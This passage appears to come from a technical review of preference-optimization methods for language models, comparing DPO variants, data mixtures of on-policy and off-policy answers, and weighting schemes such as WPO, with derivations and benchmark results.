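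SimpleMix also had the highest average on eight benchmarks that do not need a judge model, most of them multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense, beating the next best method by 0.35 to 1.01 points. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, much of its advantage over single-source DPO came from avoiding a loss. Training Tulu-3 on UltraFeedback pairs from either source alone lowered its MMLU score from 63.7 to just under 59, while the mixture left it at 63.6. Djuhera and colleagues also trained a nearly identical learner on UltraFeedback, and its score went from 62.3 to 62.5. The loss may therefore come from the particular training runs rather than from using a single source.

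### The ratio, and whether variety explains the gain

Li and Khashabi trained two learners on UltraFeedback, varying the share of on-policy pairs while keeping the total number of pairs constant. Each learner's win rate was highest when half the pairs were on-policy. The error bars showed no clear pattern across ratios. They note that Ball and colleagues found an equal split best and most stable in conventional reinforcement learning. Two learners and one dataset are a narrow basis for a general rule, but 50:50 is a reasonable default.

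The share of pairs is not quite the same as the share of influence. If a fraction $\lambda$ of the pairs is on-policy, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{on}}+(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{off}}$$

Because DPO weights all pairs equally at the first update, $\lambda$ sets the initial balance between the two sources. If the off-policy margins then grow faster, the off-policy pairs lose weight sooner and the on-policy pairs gain influence. A developer can log the average weight for each source during training to see whether this happens.

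Li and Khashabi tested whether SimpleMix succeeds simply because other models' answers add variety. They tried to get more varied answers from the learner itself, sampling four per prompt from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When they prompted it for answers different from its previous ones, DPO on the results gave a win rate of 21.4%, lower than before training. DPO on answers sampled at temperatures of 1, 2 and 3 gave 26.9%, 26.8% and 26.2%. Ordinary on-policy DPO had reached 27.3% and SimpleMix 29.4%.

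The reward model also scored these answers much lower, with average rewards between −9.4 and −10.8, compared with −3.4 for the SimpleMix data. Li and Khashabi conclude that variety does not help when it lowers quality. The controls show that a higher temperature is no substitute for other models' answers, but because quality also fell, we cannot tell from them whether variety helps at equal quality. Average reward does not fully explain the win rates either. The prompted answers and those sampled at a temperature of 3 had almost the same average reward (−10.75 and −10.77), yet their win rates differed by nearly five points.

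### Filtering the off-policy half

UltraFeedback contains many weak answers, so Li and Khashabi also asked which of its pairs to keep. They ranked the pairs by four criteria and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the top 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% or 50% by each:

- **Quality:** the sum of the two answers' rewards.
- **On-policiness:** the sum of the two answers' log-probabilities under the learner's initial checkpoint.
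- **Contrast:** the chosen answer's reward minus the rejected one's.
- **Dissimilarity:** how far apart the two answers are when the model represents each as a vector.

Filtering by quality gave the best result at every subset size except 50%. Mixing the top 40% of UltraFeedback by quality (about 24,000 pairs) with the same number of on-policy pairs did better than mixing in unfiltered off-policy data.

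The on-policiness filter adds up log-probabilities over all tokens, so it favours short answers. Its poor results are therefore weak evidence on whether the learner benefits from answers close to its own writing. Using the average log-probability per token would be a fairer test.

In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also found that quality matters most. They trained Tulu-3-8B-SFT on pairs of answers that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had scored from 0 to 9. When they held the distribution of score gaps constant, pairs whose chosen answer scored at least 8 beat pairs whose chosen answer scored 6 or less by an average of 9.35 points across several benchmarks. Score gaps of 2 or 3 between the two answers worked best, beating gaps of 1 by 1.29 benchmark points and gaps of 4 or more by 5.42.

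A filter that keeps the pairs with the largest gaps would thus select the group that did worst. But in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, a wider gap helped slightly when the chosen answers stayed the same. The harm He and colleagues measured may come partly from the prompts and answers that produce wide gaps, rather than the gaps themselves.

Djuhera and colleagues found that filtering by prompt quality or reward alone was insufficient, so they combined the two with the type of task. Their dataset, UltraMix, draws on all five datasets they studied. It is 30% smaller than the best of them and gave better results on key benchmarks.

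### Combining the sources inside the loss

SimpleMix labels the learner's answers and treats them like any others. In HyPO, by contrast, the learner's unlabelled samples enter only through the KL penalty that Song and colleagues add to the DPO loss on off-policy pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{HyPO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_w,y_l)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Differentiating the KL divergence produces two terms, one of which averages to zero because probabilities must sum to one. What remains is

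$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\Delta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

To apply this, a program samples an answer, computes $\Delta(y)$, which is its log-probability under the learner minus that under the reference model, and treats the result as a fixed coefficient. If the answer has a log-probability of −140 nats under the learner and −150 under the reference model, the coefficient is +10, and a step down the gradient makes the answer less likely. If the log-probability under the learner were −155 instead, the coefficient would be −5 and the step would make the answer more likely. HyPO thus pulls the learner back towards the reference model on text the learner itself writes, but provides no signal about which of the learner's own answers is better.

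In Li and Khashabi's comparison, HyPO beat off-policy DPO by 3.9 points on Tulu-3 with UltraFeedback, but by only 0.04 on Llama-3.1 with the same data. HyPO also must generate text throughout training, whereas SimpleMix generates its samples once, before training.

DPO-Mix-P changes which answers DPO compares. Shi, Zhou and Du (2024), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, asked how quickly DPO converges under different ways of sampling pairs. Let $d$ be the difference in reward that the learner's probabilities imply for two answers, and let $\delta$ be the true difference minus $d$, which is the error that training should remove. When the error is small, the correction that DPO makes for a pair is proportional to

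$$\sigma'(d)\,\delta,\qquad \sigma'(d)=\frac{1}{2+e^{d}+e^{-d}}$$

The factor $\sigma'(d)$ is the slope of the sigmoid. It is 0.25 when $d$ is 0 and about 0.045 when $d$ is 3, so DPO corrects errors more slowly in pairs whose implied rewards are already far apart. DPO-Mix-P compensates by sampling such pairs more often. One part of its training signal comes from answers drawn uniformly and contributes 2. The other part pairs answers that have a high implied reward with answers that have a low one, and contributes $e^{d}+e^{-d}$. The sum of the two is $1/\sigma'(d)$, which exactly cancels the slope.

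With the right step size, one update then leaves an error proportional to the square of the previous error. Under uniform sampling, each update shrinks the error only by a roughly constant factor. Shi and colleagues prove that each such update multiplies the error by at most 0.588. At that rate, a thousandfold reduction takes about 13 updates. The proof assumes exact gradients and a separate parameter for every possible answer.

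Nobody can sample uniformly from all possible texts, so the practical version uses two blends of the learner and the reference model. One is proportional to $\pi_\theta^{3/2}\pi_{\text{ref}}^{-1/2}$, which exaggerates the learner's changes since training began, and the other to $\pi_\theta^{1/2}\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1/2}$, which goes halfway back to the reference model. Shi and colleagues report improvements over ordinary DPO of 7.4% on Safe-RLHF, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, and 5.4% on a second dataset. Li and Khashabi list DPO-Mix-P among the methods that combine on-policy and off-policy data, but it uses no other model's answers, and its lower scores reflect that absence as much as a weakness in the sampling.

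DPO with Penalization (DPOP) adds a third answer to each preference pair. Sun (2026), in *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization*, generates a greedy answer $y_g$ from the reference model by always taking the likeliest next token, and stores it before training. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}+\lambda_{\text{pen}}\,\max(-m,0)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pen}}(y_g)$$

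$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pen}}(y_g)=-\frac{2}{\beta_p}\log\sigma\big(-\beta_p\,\bar\ell(y_g)-\gamma_p\big)$$

where $m$ is the learner's margin, $\bar\ell(y_g)$ is the average log-probability per token of the greedy answer, and $\lambda_{\text{pen}}$, $\beta_p$ and $\gamma_p$ are settings. With $\beta_p$ = 1 and $\gamma_p$ = 0, the penalty is 1.2 for a greedy answer averaging −0.2 nats per token and 0.1 for one averaging −3. Training therefore makes the learner less likely to give its original default answer.

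The penalty applies only while the learner assigns a higher probability to the rejected answer than to the chosen one. DPO can give such pairs little weight once their margin has improved on the reference margin, but DPOP still penalizes them. At a margin of −14, for example, its penalty has a coefficient of 14. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* calls this problem with DPO "premature satisfaction" and proposes a different change. Its method, Hybrid-DPO, is also abbreviated to HyPO but is unrelated to the HyPO of Song and colleagues.

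DPOP raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on AlpacaEval 2 from 41.8% with DPO to 46.4%, and that of Gemma-2-9B from 66.9% to 78.2%. The best competing methods reached 44.0% and 74.9%. Sun selected DPOP's settings by their scores on the same benchmark, which probably inflates the results. The penalty also treats the greedy answer as bad although no one has judged it, a risk Sun acknowledges.

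The Gemma experiment also does not test the value of a stronger model's answers. *InCo-DPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the dataset as already containing on-policy samples, so the greedy answer was one more answer from the same model.

### Pairs with one answer from each source

A cross-source pair compares the learner's answer with another model's. To test such pairs, He and colleagues collected four answers per prompt from Tulu-3-8B-SFT and four from other open models, then trained on four pairs per prompt. One version used only off-policy pairs, another used only on-policy pairs, and a third paired one on-policy answer with each of the four off-policy answers. All versions had the same distribution of score gaps, and the higher-scoring answer in each pair was the chosen one.

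The cross-source pairs scored highest, beating purely off-policy pairs by 1.38 points and purely on-policy pairs by 2.56, averaged over the benchmarks. When He and colleagues added cross-source pairing to a dataset of 14,000 pairs that they had already improved in other ways, the average rose by less, from 43.96 to 44.61. They did not compare cross-source pairs with an equal mixture of on-policy and off-policy pairs, so their experiment does not show whether their design is better than SimpleMix.

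Scores fell when an answer's source determined its label. He and colleagues kept the equal split but always paired a high-scoring chosen answer from one source with a low-scoring rejected answer from the other. The average over three benchmarks fell from 29.4 to 23.4 when the chosen answer was always on-policy, and to 15.9 when it was always off-policy. The latter is slightly below the learner's average of 16.9 before any preference training.

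Wang and colleagues tried something similar with a stronger model. They always used the stronger model's answer as the chosen one and the learner's as the rejected one, and dropped any pair in which the learner's answer had the higher reward. This worked worse than training on the learner's answers alone.

| Design | Answers in each pair | How the chosen answer is decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
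| SimpleMix | Probably both from one source | By reward | About 4.5 points above single-source DPO |
| He and colleagues, free roles | One from each source | By score | 1.38 points above off-policy pairs, 2.56 above on-policy pairs |
| He and colleagues, learner always chosen | One from each source | By source | 6.0 points below free roles |
| He and colleagues, other model always chosen | One from each source | By source | 13.5 points below free roles |
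| Wang and colleagues | One from each source | By source, after dropping pairs that the learner's answer would win | Below on-policy pairs |

Wang and colleagues suggest that forcing the roles adds noise, because on some prompts the learner's answer is better. But they had already removed the pairs from those prompts, so the remaining labels all agreed with the reward model. This also left the dataset with no examples in which the learner's answer won.

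He and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that when the learner's own answers are always rejected, training keeps suppressing what the learner would naturally write. This cannot fully explain the drop in performance, which also occurred when the learner's answers were always chosen. Their other explanation, that the learner picks up superficial differences between the sources, fits both cases. Pairing high-scoring answers with low-scoring ones also probably widened the score gaps, which may have contributed.

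Fixed roles do not always fail. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, a learner trained to prefer good fixed answers to its own fresh ones did slightly better than one fine-tuned on the good answers alone. Both that learner and Tulu-3-8B-SFT had been through only supervised fine-tuning, so their stage of training does not explain why their results differ. No experiment has yet varied both the quality of the chosen answers and whether the roles are fixed.

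### The style shortcut

Answers from two models usually differ in length, formatting and phrasing as well as in quality. If one source supplies most of the chosen answers, the learner can reduce its loss by copying that source's style without learning what makes an answer good.

A small calculation shows how strong this incentive is. Suppose the off-policy answer is the chosen one in a fraction $q$ of cross-source pairs, and suppose that the learner can tell the answers apart only by their source. Let $b$ be the extra implied reward that it gives to the off-policy manner. The average DPO loss is then

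$$-q\log\sigma(b)-(1-q)\log\sigma(-b)$$

which is lowest at $b=\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. If each source wins half the time, $b$ is zero and the manner earns no reward. If the off-policy answer wins 80% of the time, $b$ is 1.39, which at β = 0.1 means a shift of about 14 nats towards the off-policy manner. If it always wins, there is no finite minimum, and the learner can keep lowering the loss by exaggerating the difference.

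Dropping the pairs that the learner's answer would win can therefore do harm, because it raises $q$ to one. Pairs with both answers from the learner avoid this problem, because the source cannot predict the label. The varied pool of models behind UltraFeedback also limits it. A developer who builds cross-source pairs can compute $q$ before training to see how well the source alone predicts the label. However, some preference for the stronger model's style may be deserved. If its answers are better partly because they are clearer or better organised, imitating them is an improvement.

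In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) studied the shortcut in a task where they could separate style from content. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on synthetic text about 265 articles, then used DPO to help it recall what it had learned. Every pair used the reference answer as the chosen answer and the learner's own answer as the rejected one. A judge model rated only about a third of the rejected answers factually wrong. The rest differed from the reference answers only in style, so DPO was training the model against correct knowledge.

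Their remedy keeps the normal labels for pairs with a factual difference and swaps them for pairs that differ only in style. If a fraction $p$ of the pairs has a factual difference, each swapped pair gets a weight of

$$w=\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With $p$ = 0.33, $w$ is 0.49. Of 100 pairs, 33 push the learner towards the style of the reference answers, and the other 67, each weighted 0.49, push it back by the same total amount. The style signal cancels and the factual signal remains. The cancellation is exact only at the first update, and it assumes that the difference in style is the same in every pair.

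On multiple-choice questions about the articles, the learner scored 56.2% before preference training. The table gives the best checkpoint for each method.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| DPO with its original settings | 52.8% |
| DPO with its best settings | 56.5% |
| SamPO, which corrects for length only | 57.3% |
| Style-debiased DPO without swapped labels | 55.8% |
| Style-debiased DPO | 59.2% |

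Correcting for length recovered part of the loss, so length was only part of the shortcut. Style-debiased DPO averaged 58.6% over three random seeds, with a standard deviation of 1.75 points.

The contrast was larger on AToKE, a benchmark of facts that change over time, where 85% of the pairs differed only in style. Ordinary DPO lowered accuracy from 0.885 to 0.738, while the new method raised it to 0.982. Yamamoto and Kawahara ran that experiment with a single seed, but saw the same pattern in two other models.

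Their tasks have factual answers, so a judge can decide whether two answers differ only in style. This is much harder in open-ended chat, where style is part of quality. The same arithmetic suggests a simpler correction for ordinary cross-source pairs, which is to keep the true labels and weight pairs won by the less successful source by $q/(1-q)$, where $q$ is now the more successful source's share of wins. At $q$ = 0.8 the weight is 4. This would cancel the average pull towards one source at the first update, but it would also discard any real advantage that comes with that source's style, and it cannot work when one source wins every pair.

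### What open recipes use

Open model developers use quite different mixtures. The *Tulu 3* preference data mix the two sources, so the learner's own text can be either the chosen or the rejected answer in a pair. Djuhera and colleagues compared datasets under constant training settings, and this one had the highest average over 14 benchmarks for both main learners (see table).

| Dataset | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
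|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| Tulu 3 preference data | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| ORPO mixture | 52.1 | 58.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.4 | 58.4 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.2 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer | 50.4 | 57.0 |

Both learners had first been fine-tuned on Tulu 3's supervised data. The Llama learner is therefore close to the model that wrote the on-policy answers in Tulu 3's preference data, while for Qwen every answer is off-policy. The Tulu 3 preference data led the next best dataset by 1.9 points on Llama and 1.0 on Qwen. The larger lead on Llama is consistent with a benefit from on-policy answers, but a difference of less than a point is weak evidence. The lead on Qwen must come from something else, such as the dataset's size, its range of tasks or the quality of its answers. Code-Preference-Pairs, a specialised dataset, gave both learners their best coding scores but lowered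 Llama's scores on several tests of reasoning and common sense.

Olmo 3 uses delta-learning pairs, in which neither answer is the learner's. A stronger model writes the chosen answer and a weaker one writes the rejected answer, so the difference between the two models provides the label. Here too, each answer's source fixes its role, so the learner could take a shortcut and tell the answers apart by style. But unlike the forced pairings that failed, this method does not directly suppress what the learner would write, because the rejected answers are not its own. It also needs no sampling from the learner and no reward model to label each pair. However, the learner is never trained on its own mistakes.

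## Weighting pairs by how likely the learner is to write them

SimpleMix gives off-policy pairs the same weight as on-policy ones, however unlikely the learner is to write their answers. Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO), from Zhou and colleagues, multiplies each pair's DPO loss by a weight based on how likely the learner is to write the two answers. It works with any mixture of sources and doesn't require knowing which model wrote each answer.

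### From imagined resampling to a weighted loss

The derivation treats the preference dataset as a lookup table. Given a prompt and two answers, the table returns a label if the dataset contains that pair, and nothing otherwise. Zhou and colleagues then imagine using it to build an on-policy dataset:

1. Draw a prompt at random from the original dataset.
2. Sample two answers from the current learner.
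3. Look up the pair. Keep it if the table has a label for it and discard it if not.
4. Repeat without limit, then run DPO on the pairs that remain.

Each pair turns up in proportion to the chance that the learner writes both answers. Running DPO on the new dataset is therefore equivalent to running it on the old one with that chance as a weight:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{WPO}}=-\,w(x,y_w)\,w(x,y_l)\,\log\sigma\big(\beta(m-m_{\text{ref}})\big),\qquad w(x,y)=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

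The sampling itself is infeasible. If both answers have 300 tokens and a log-probability of −0.5 nats per token, the learner writes the pair with probability $e^{-300}$, or about once in $10^{130}$ attempts. The weighted loss avoids the sampling, but its weights are just as extreme. A second pair of the same length at −1.5 nats per token has a probability of $e^{-900}$, so the first would get $e^{600}$ times its weight, and a few pairs would determine the result of the whole run.

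WPO therefore replaces each answer's probability by its average per token, taken on the log scale:

$$w(x,y)=\exp\Big(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big)$$

The answers in the example now have weights of 0.61 and 0.22, and their pairs have weights of 0.37 and 0.05, a ratio of about 7. These weights are usable, but they no longer match the imagined resampling, in which the second pair would practically never occur. The derivation gives a reason to weight the pairs but doesn't determine how large the weights should be.

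The weight also depends on the parameters being trained. If the gradient passed through it, the learner could lower the loss by making both answers less probable, which would shrink the weight without improving the preference. WPO stops the gradient there and treats the weight as a constant at each update:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{WPO}}=-\beta\,w(x,y_w)\,w(x,y_l)\,\sigma\big(-\beta(m-m_{\text{ref}})\big)\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

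WPO changes only the size of each pair's gradient and keeps the same direction as DPO. It recomputes the weights at every update from token probabilities that DPO already needs, so it requires no text generation during training.

### Aligning the weights

The learner's own answers should all have a weight of 1, but the formula above gives many of them much less. When several next words would do equally well, each has a low probability, which lowers the answer's weight even if the learner wrote it. When Zhou and colleagues sampled answers from a Mistral model, the weights varied widely.

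They correct this by comparing each token's probability with how predictable that position is. Greedy alignment divides it by the probability of the likeliest token. Sampled alignment, the default, divides it by the average probability of a token that the learner samples there:

$$w(x,y)=\exp\Big(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\sum_{v}\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})^2}\Big)$$

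Suppose every position has three possible tokens, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The sum of their squares is 0.38. A long answer sampled from the learner would then have a typical weight of 0.36 without alignment, 0.71 with greedy alignment and 0.94 with sampled alignment. Sampled alignment can give weights above 1. An answer that takes the most likely token at every position would have a weight of 0.5/0.38, or about 1.3.

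Aligned weights still average over tokens, so an answer can get a high weight despite containing a few very improbable tokens. If 290 tokens in a 300-token answer have a log-ratio of zero and the other ten have −10, the answer gets a weight of 0.72, although those ten tokens make it $e^{100}$ times less likely. A high consistency weight therefore means that the learner assigns reasonable probability to most of the tokens, but not necessarily that it could produce the whole answer.

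### What the weights do to mixed data

Suppose on-policy answers have a weight of 0.95 and off-policy answers 0.5. A pair then has a weight of about 0.90 if both answers are on-policy, 0.48 if it is cross-source and 0.25 if both are off-policy. In a pool with equal numbers of on-policy and off-policy pairs, and no cross-source pairs, the off-policy half has 0.25/(0.25 + 0.90), or about 22%, of the total weight. The two sources would have equal weight if the pool had 3.6 times as many off-policy pairs as on-policy ones.

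A developer who combines WPO with SimpleMix's 50:50 ratio is therefore training on a mix closer to 80:20. If every pair in the dataset were cross-source, WPO would have much less effect, because all pairs would have a weight of roughly 0.48, and a shared factor acts mainly like a lower learning rate.

For their mixed data, Zhou and colleagues used the pairs described earlier, which are drawn from six candidate answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, five from the learner's initial checkpoint and one from GPT-4 Turbo. They sampled the learner's answers at a temperature of 0.7, choosing each token from the most likely ones that together hold 95% of the probability. Some prompts yielded no acceptable pair, and a larger version of the dataset uses the original UltraFeedback pairs for those prompts.

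The smaller version has only one off-policy candidate per prompt, so none of its pairs can have two off-policy answers. If the pairs were random, a third would include GPT-4 Turbo's answer. Selection by score probably makes that answer the chosen one more often than the rejected one, which would make the style shortcut possible.

### Results

Zhou and colleagues trained two learners, a Mistral-7B model with only supervised fine-tuning and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with five random seeds per setting. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the length-controlled win rate across seeds.

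| Data | Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 9.5% | 26.0% |
| Off-policy (UltraFeedback) | DPO | 20.6% ± 0.7 | 28.2% ± 0.5 |
| Off-policy (UltraFeedback) | WPO | 24.4% ± 1.4 | 33.8% ± 1.3 |
| Mixed | DPO | 37.9% ± 1.2 | 44.2% ± 1.2 |
| Mixed | WPO | 42.0% ± 1.7 | 45.8% ± 1.3 |
| Mixed, gaps filled from UltraFeedback | WPO | 43.1% ± 1.1 | 48.6% ± 1.3 |

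On off-policy data, weighting added 3.8 points for Mistral and 5.6 for Llama-3, both several times the standard error of the difference. On mixed data, it added 4.1 points for Mistral but only 1.6 for Llama-3, about twice the standard error. WPO also won most head-to-head comparisons with DPO on MT-Bench, a set of 80 difficult questions, with win rates of 60% and 58% after off-policy training and 56% and 55% after mixed training.

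Changing the data raised scores far more than changing the weights did. Moving from UltraFeedback to mixed data raised DPO's score by 17.3 points for Mistral and 16.0 for Llama-3. Some of this gain may come from how it was measured. GPT-4 Turbo wrote one of the candidate answers in the training data and scored all of them, and it was also both the opponent and the judge on the benchmark. The learners may therefore have been trained to write the kind of answer that GPT-4 Turbo rates highly.

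Zhou and colleagues also ran WPO on purely on-policy data. Mixed data was best for both learners. Off-policy data was slightly better than on-policy data for Mistral, while the reverse held for Llama-3. Zhou and colleagues attribute this difference to the lower quality of Mistral's samples, which fits Sun and colleagues' later finding that weaker learners benefit more from off-policy data at first.

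Aligning the weights accounts for more than half of the off-policy gain on Mistral. DPO scored 20.6%, unaligned weights 22.0%, greedy alignment 23.0% and sampled alignment 24.4%. Each of these increases is about as large as the spread between seeds, but the methods ranked in the same order on MT-Bench.

The weights can also multiply losses other than DPO's. On Mistral with off-policy data, weighting raised the win rate from 25.0% to 29.4% for IPO, which uses a squared loss, and from 21.5% to 21.9% for SimPO, which uses per-token averages and no reference model. For KTO, which learns from single answers labelled good or bad, the win rate rose from 14.9% to 21.1%. Each answer in KTO has its own weight, and within a batch the weights of the good answers sum to one, as do those of the bad answers. The SimPO and KTO baselines were checkpoints published by other developers, so differences in training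 may explain part of those two gains.

However, WPO averaged 0.2 to 1.4 points lower than DPO on six tests of knowledge and reasoning, where scores do not depend on a judge's preferences. This held for all four combinations of learner and data. The largest loss was on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Llama-3 solved 75.8% of them before preference training, 75.1% after DPO on mixed data and 66.7% after WPO on the same data.

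Over five epochs of training on UltraFeedback, DPO's results fell sharply after the second epoch while WPO's stayed steady, possibly because WPO gives a rejected answer less weight as the learner stops writing it. In speech synthesis, however, *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (Vu, Zhao and Wang, 2026) found that WPO degraded much as DPO did when β dropped from 0.1 to 0.01, so the weighting does not protect against instability in general.

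### Weighting by one answer only

WPO multiplies two weights, one for each answer in the pair. Zhou and colleagues tested what each weight contributes by dropping the other. With the weights from the earlier example, the three versions treat pairs as follows:

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Both weights (WPO) | Rejected answer's weight only | Chosen answer's weight only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
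| Learner | Learner | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Other model | Learner | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Learner | Other model | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Other model | Other model | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Weighting by the rejected answer alone generally did about as well as full WPO. Weighting by the chosen answer alone was always worse than WPO, and in most settings worse than unweighted DPO. Zhou and colleagues conclude that most of WPO's benefit comes from favouring pairs whose rejected answer is close to what the learner writes.

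A plausible explanation for this is that giving a pair a low weight loses little if the learner would never write the rejected answer anyway. An improbable chosen answer, however, may be improbable because it contains something the learner does not yet do. Weighting by the chosen answer favours pairs that recommend what the learner already writes.

This matters most when the chosen answer comes from a stronger model. If GPT-4 Turbo's correct solution beats the learner's typical mistake, full WPO gives the pair about half the weight of an on-policy pair, the same as a pair in which the learner's answer beats a weak model's. Weighting by the rejected answer alone keeps the first pair's weight at 0.95 and reduces only the second's. This retains more of the stronger model's signal than full WPO, apparently without lowering the win rate.

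The evidence for this choice is incomplete, because Zhou and colleagues show the one-sided results in a chart without breaking them down by the source of the chosen answer. The rejected-only weight also favours pairs in which another model's answer is chosen and the learner's is rejected, which are the pairs that encourage the style shortcut. Datasets made up only of such pairs did badly in experiments by He and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues. The rejected-only weight is safest where the learner's answer also wins a fair share of the cross-source pairs.

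### The missing source probability

WPO aims to make off-policy data behave like samples from the learner. Importance weighting, the standard way to do this, multiplies each sample by its importance ratio, which is the answer's probability under the learner divided by its probability under the model that produced it. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) object that WPO uses only the numerator of this ratio. They show that its weight is correct only if the model that produced the data was equally likely to write every possible answer.

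Suppose answers come in two styles, formal and casual, each with the same number of equally likely wordings. The source writes formally 90% of the time, and the learner 50% of the time. WPO without alignment gives every answer from the source the same weight, because the learner is equally likely to write any of them, so formal answers keep about 90% of the total weight. Importance ratios weight formal answers by 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 and casual ones by 0.5/0.1 = 5, which gives each style about half the total weight, matching the learner's even split.

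Ackermann and colleagues nevertheless call WPO's weight a reasonable heuristic, particularly when the source's probabilities are unknown. This is usually the case with UltraFeedback, whose 17 models include closed ones. In their experiments, WPO scored higher than DPO in three of six settings and lower in the other three, although they write that it consistently improved on DPO. In the only setting with several seeds, a summarisation task with a one-billion-parameter model, WPO scored 47.0% to DPO's 43.7%. In the two chatbot settings, it scored 1.5 and 3.1 points lower than DPO. All the training answers came from the learner's initial checkpoint, so these results provide little evidence about how WPO performs on data from stronger models.

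### A true importance ratio for a mixed pool

Suppose a fraction $\lambda$ of the pairs consists of two answers by the learner's initial checkpoint $\pi_0$, and the rest of two answers by another model $\mu$. Since either source could have produced a given pair, the denominator must include both:

$$\rho(y_1,y_2)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)}{\lambda\,\pi_0(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_0(y_2\mid x)+(1-\lambda)\,\mu(y_1\mid x)\,\mu(y_2\mid x)}$$

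At the first update the learner equals $\pi_0$, so the ratio cannot exceed $1/\lambda$, which is 2 for an equal mixture. An on-policy pair that the other model would hardly ever write gets almost exactly this maximum. If a pair instead comes from a stronger model, and each answer has a log-probability of −150 nats under that model and −450 under the learner, the ratio is about $2e^{-600}$, which is effectively zero.

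An exact correction thus removes the stronger model's half of the data. It aims to reproduce training on the learner's own samples, which would never include those answers. In the earlier example, WPO leaves that half with about 22% of the weight only because it averages over tokens, which departs from the theory.

The ratio becomes unstable as training moves the learner away from $\pi_0$, because it is a product over all tokens and small changes accumulate. Suppose each token's log-ratio in the on-policy pairs varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1 nats, or roughly a 10% change in the token's probability. For a pair with 600 tokens in total, the log-ratio then has a standard deviation of 2.4 nats. If it is normally distributed, the effective number of on-policy pairs falls by a factor of $e^{6}$, or about 400, so 60,000 pairs would be as informative as about 150 equally weighted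 ones.

The formula applies to two random answers from a source, but most dataset recipes keep the best and worst of several. This selection also changes the distribution, so an exact ratio would have to account for it.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, use the whole-answer ratio with DPO, but put an upper limit on it to control the variance. (Their printed formula takes a maximum where an upper limit needs a minimum.) They assume that the reference model wrote the data, so a pair's weight is

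$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}=e^{\Delta(y_w)+\Delta(y_l)}$$

This weight is 1 for every pair at the first update, whichever model wrote it, so both halves of a mixed pool initially get the same weight. The weight then changes as training changes the probabilities of the answers. If the chosen answer gains 8 nats of log-probability and the rejected one loses 8, the pair keeps its full weight. If they instead lose 10 and 26 nats respectively, the margin changes by the same amount, but the weight drops to $e^{-36}$ and the pair effectively stops pushing both answers down. Nguyen and colleagues found that the method reduced the decline in performance during long training, especially at small values of β.

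Ackermann and colleagues instead apply importance ratios when training a reward model, and flatten them by raising them to the power 0.001. A ratio of $e^{300}$ becomes 1.35, so the weights are close to uniform. Most of the method's early gain came from moving the reference for the KL penalty to a more recent version of the learner. In a summarisation experiment with one seed, this change raised the win rate from 59.6% with ordinary reinforcement learning to 67.5%, and adding the reweighted reward model raised it to 68.6%. A further round of both raised it to 71.7%.

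### Avoiding the whole-answer ratio

Three methods from 2026 avoid multiplying ratios across a whole answer. One corrects individual tokens, another changes the labels, and the third uses a training target that does not depend on the source of the data. None was designed to replace WPO on mixed preference pairs.

*Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces selective importance sampling for reinforcement learning on answers from slightly older versions of the learner. For each token, the method computes $w_t$, the ratio of its current probability to its old one, and $M_t$, the largest ratio any token could have at that position. It accepts the token with probability $w_t/M_t$. Accepted tokens get a weight of 1, and rejected tokens keep $w_t$.

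Suppose the old probabilities of three tokens are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the current ones are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The ratios of current to old are 1.2, 1 and 0.5. Dividing each ratio by the largest gives acceptance probabilities of 1, 0.83 and 0.42. The accepted tokens then occur in the proportions 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which match the current learner's probabilities.

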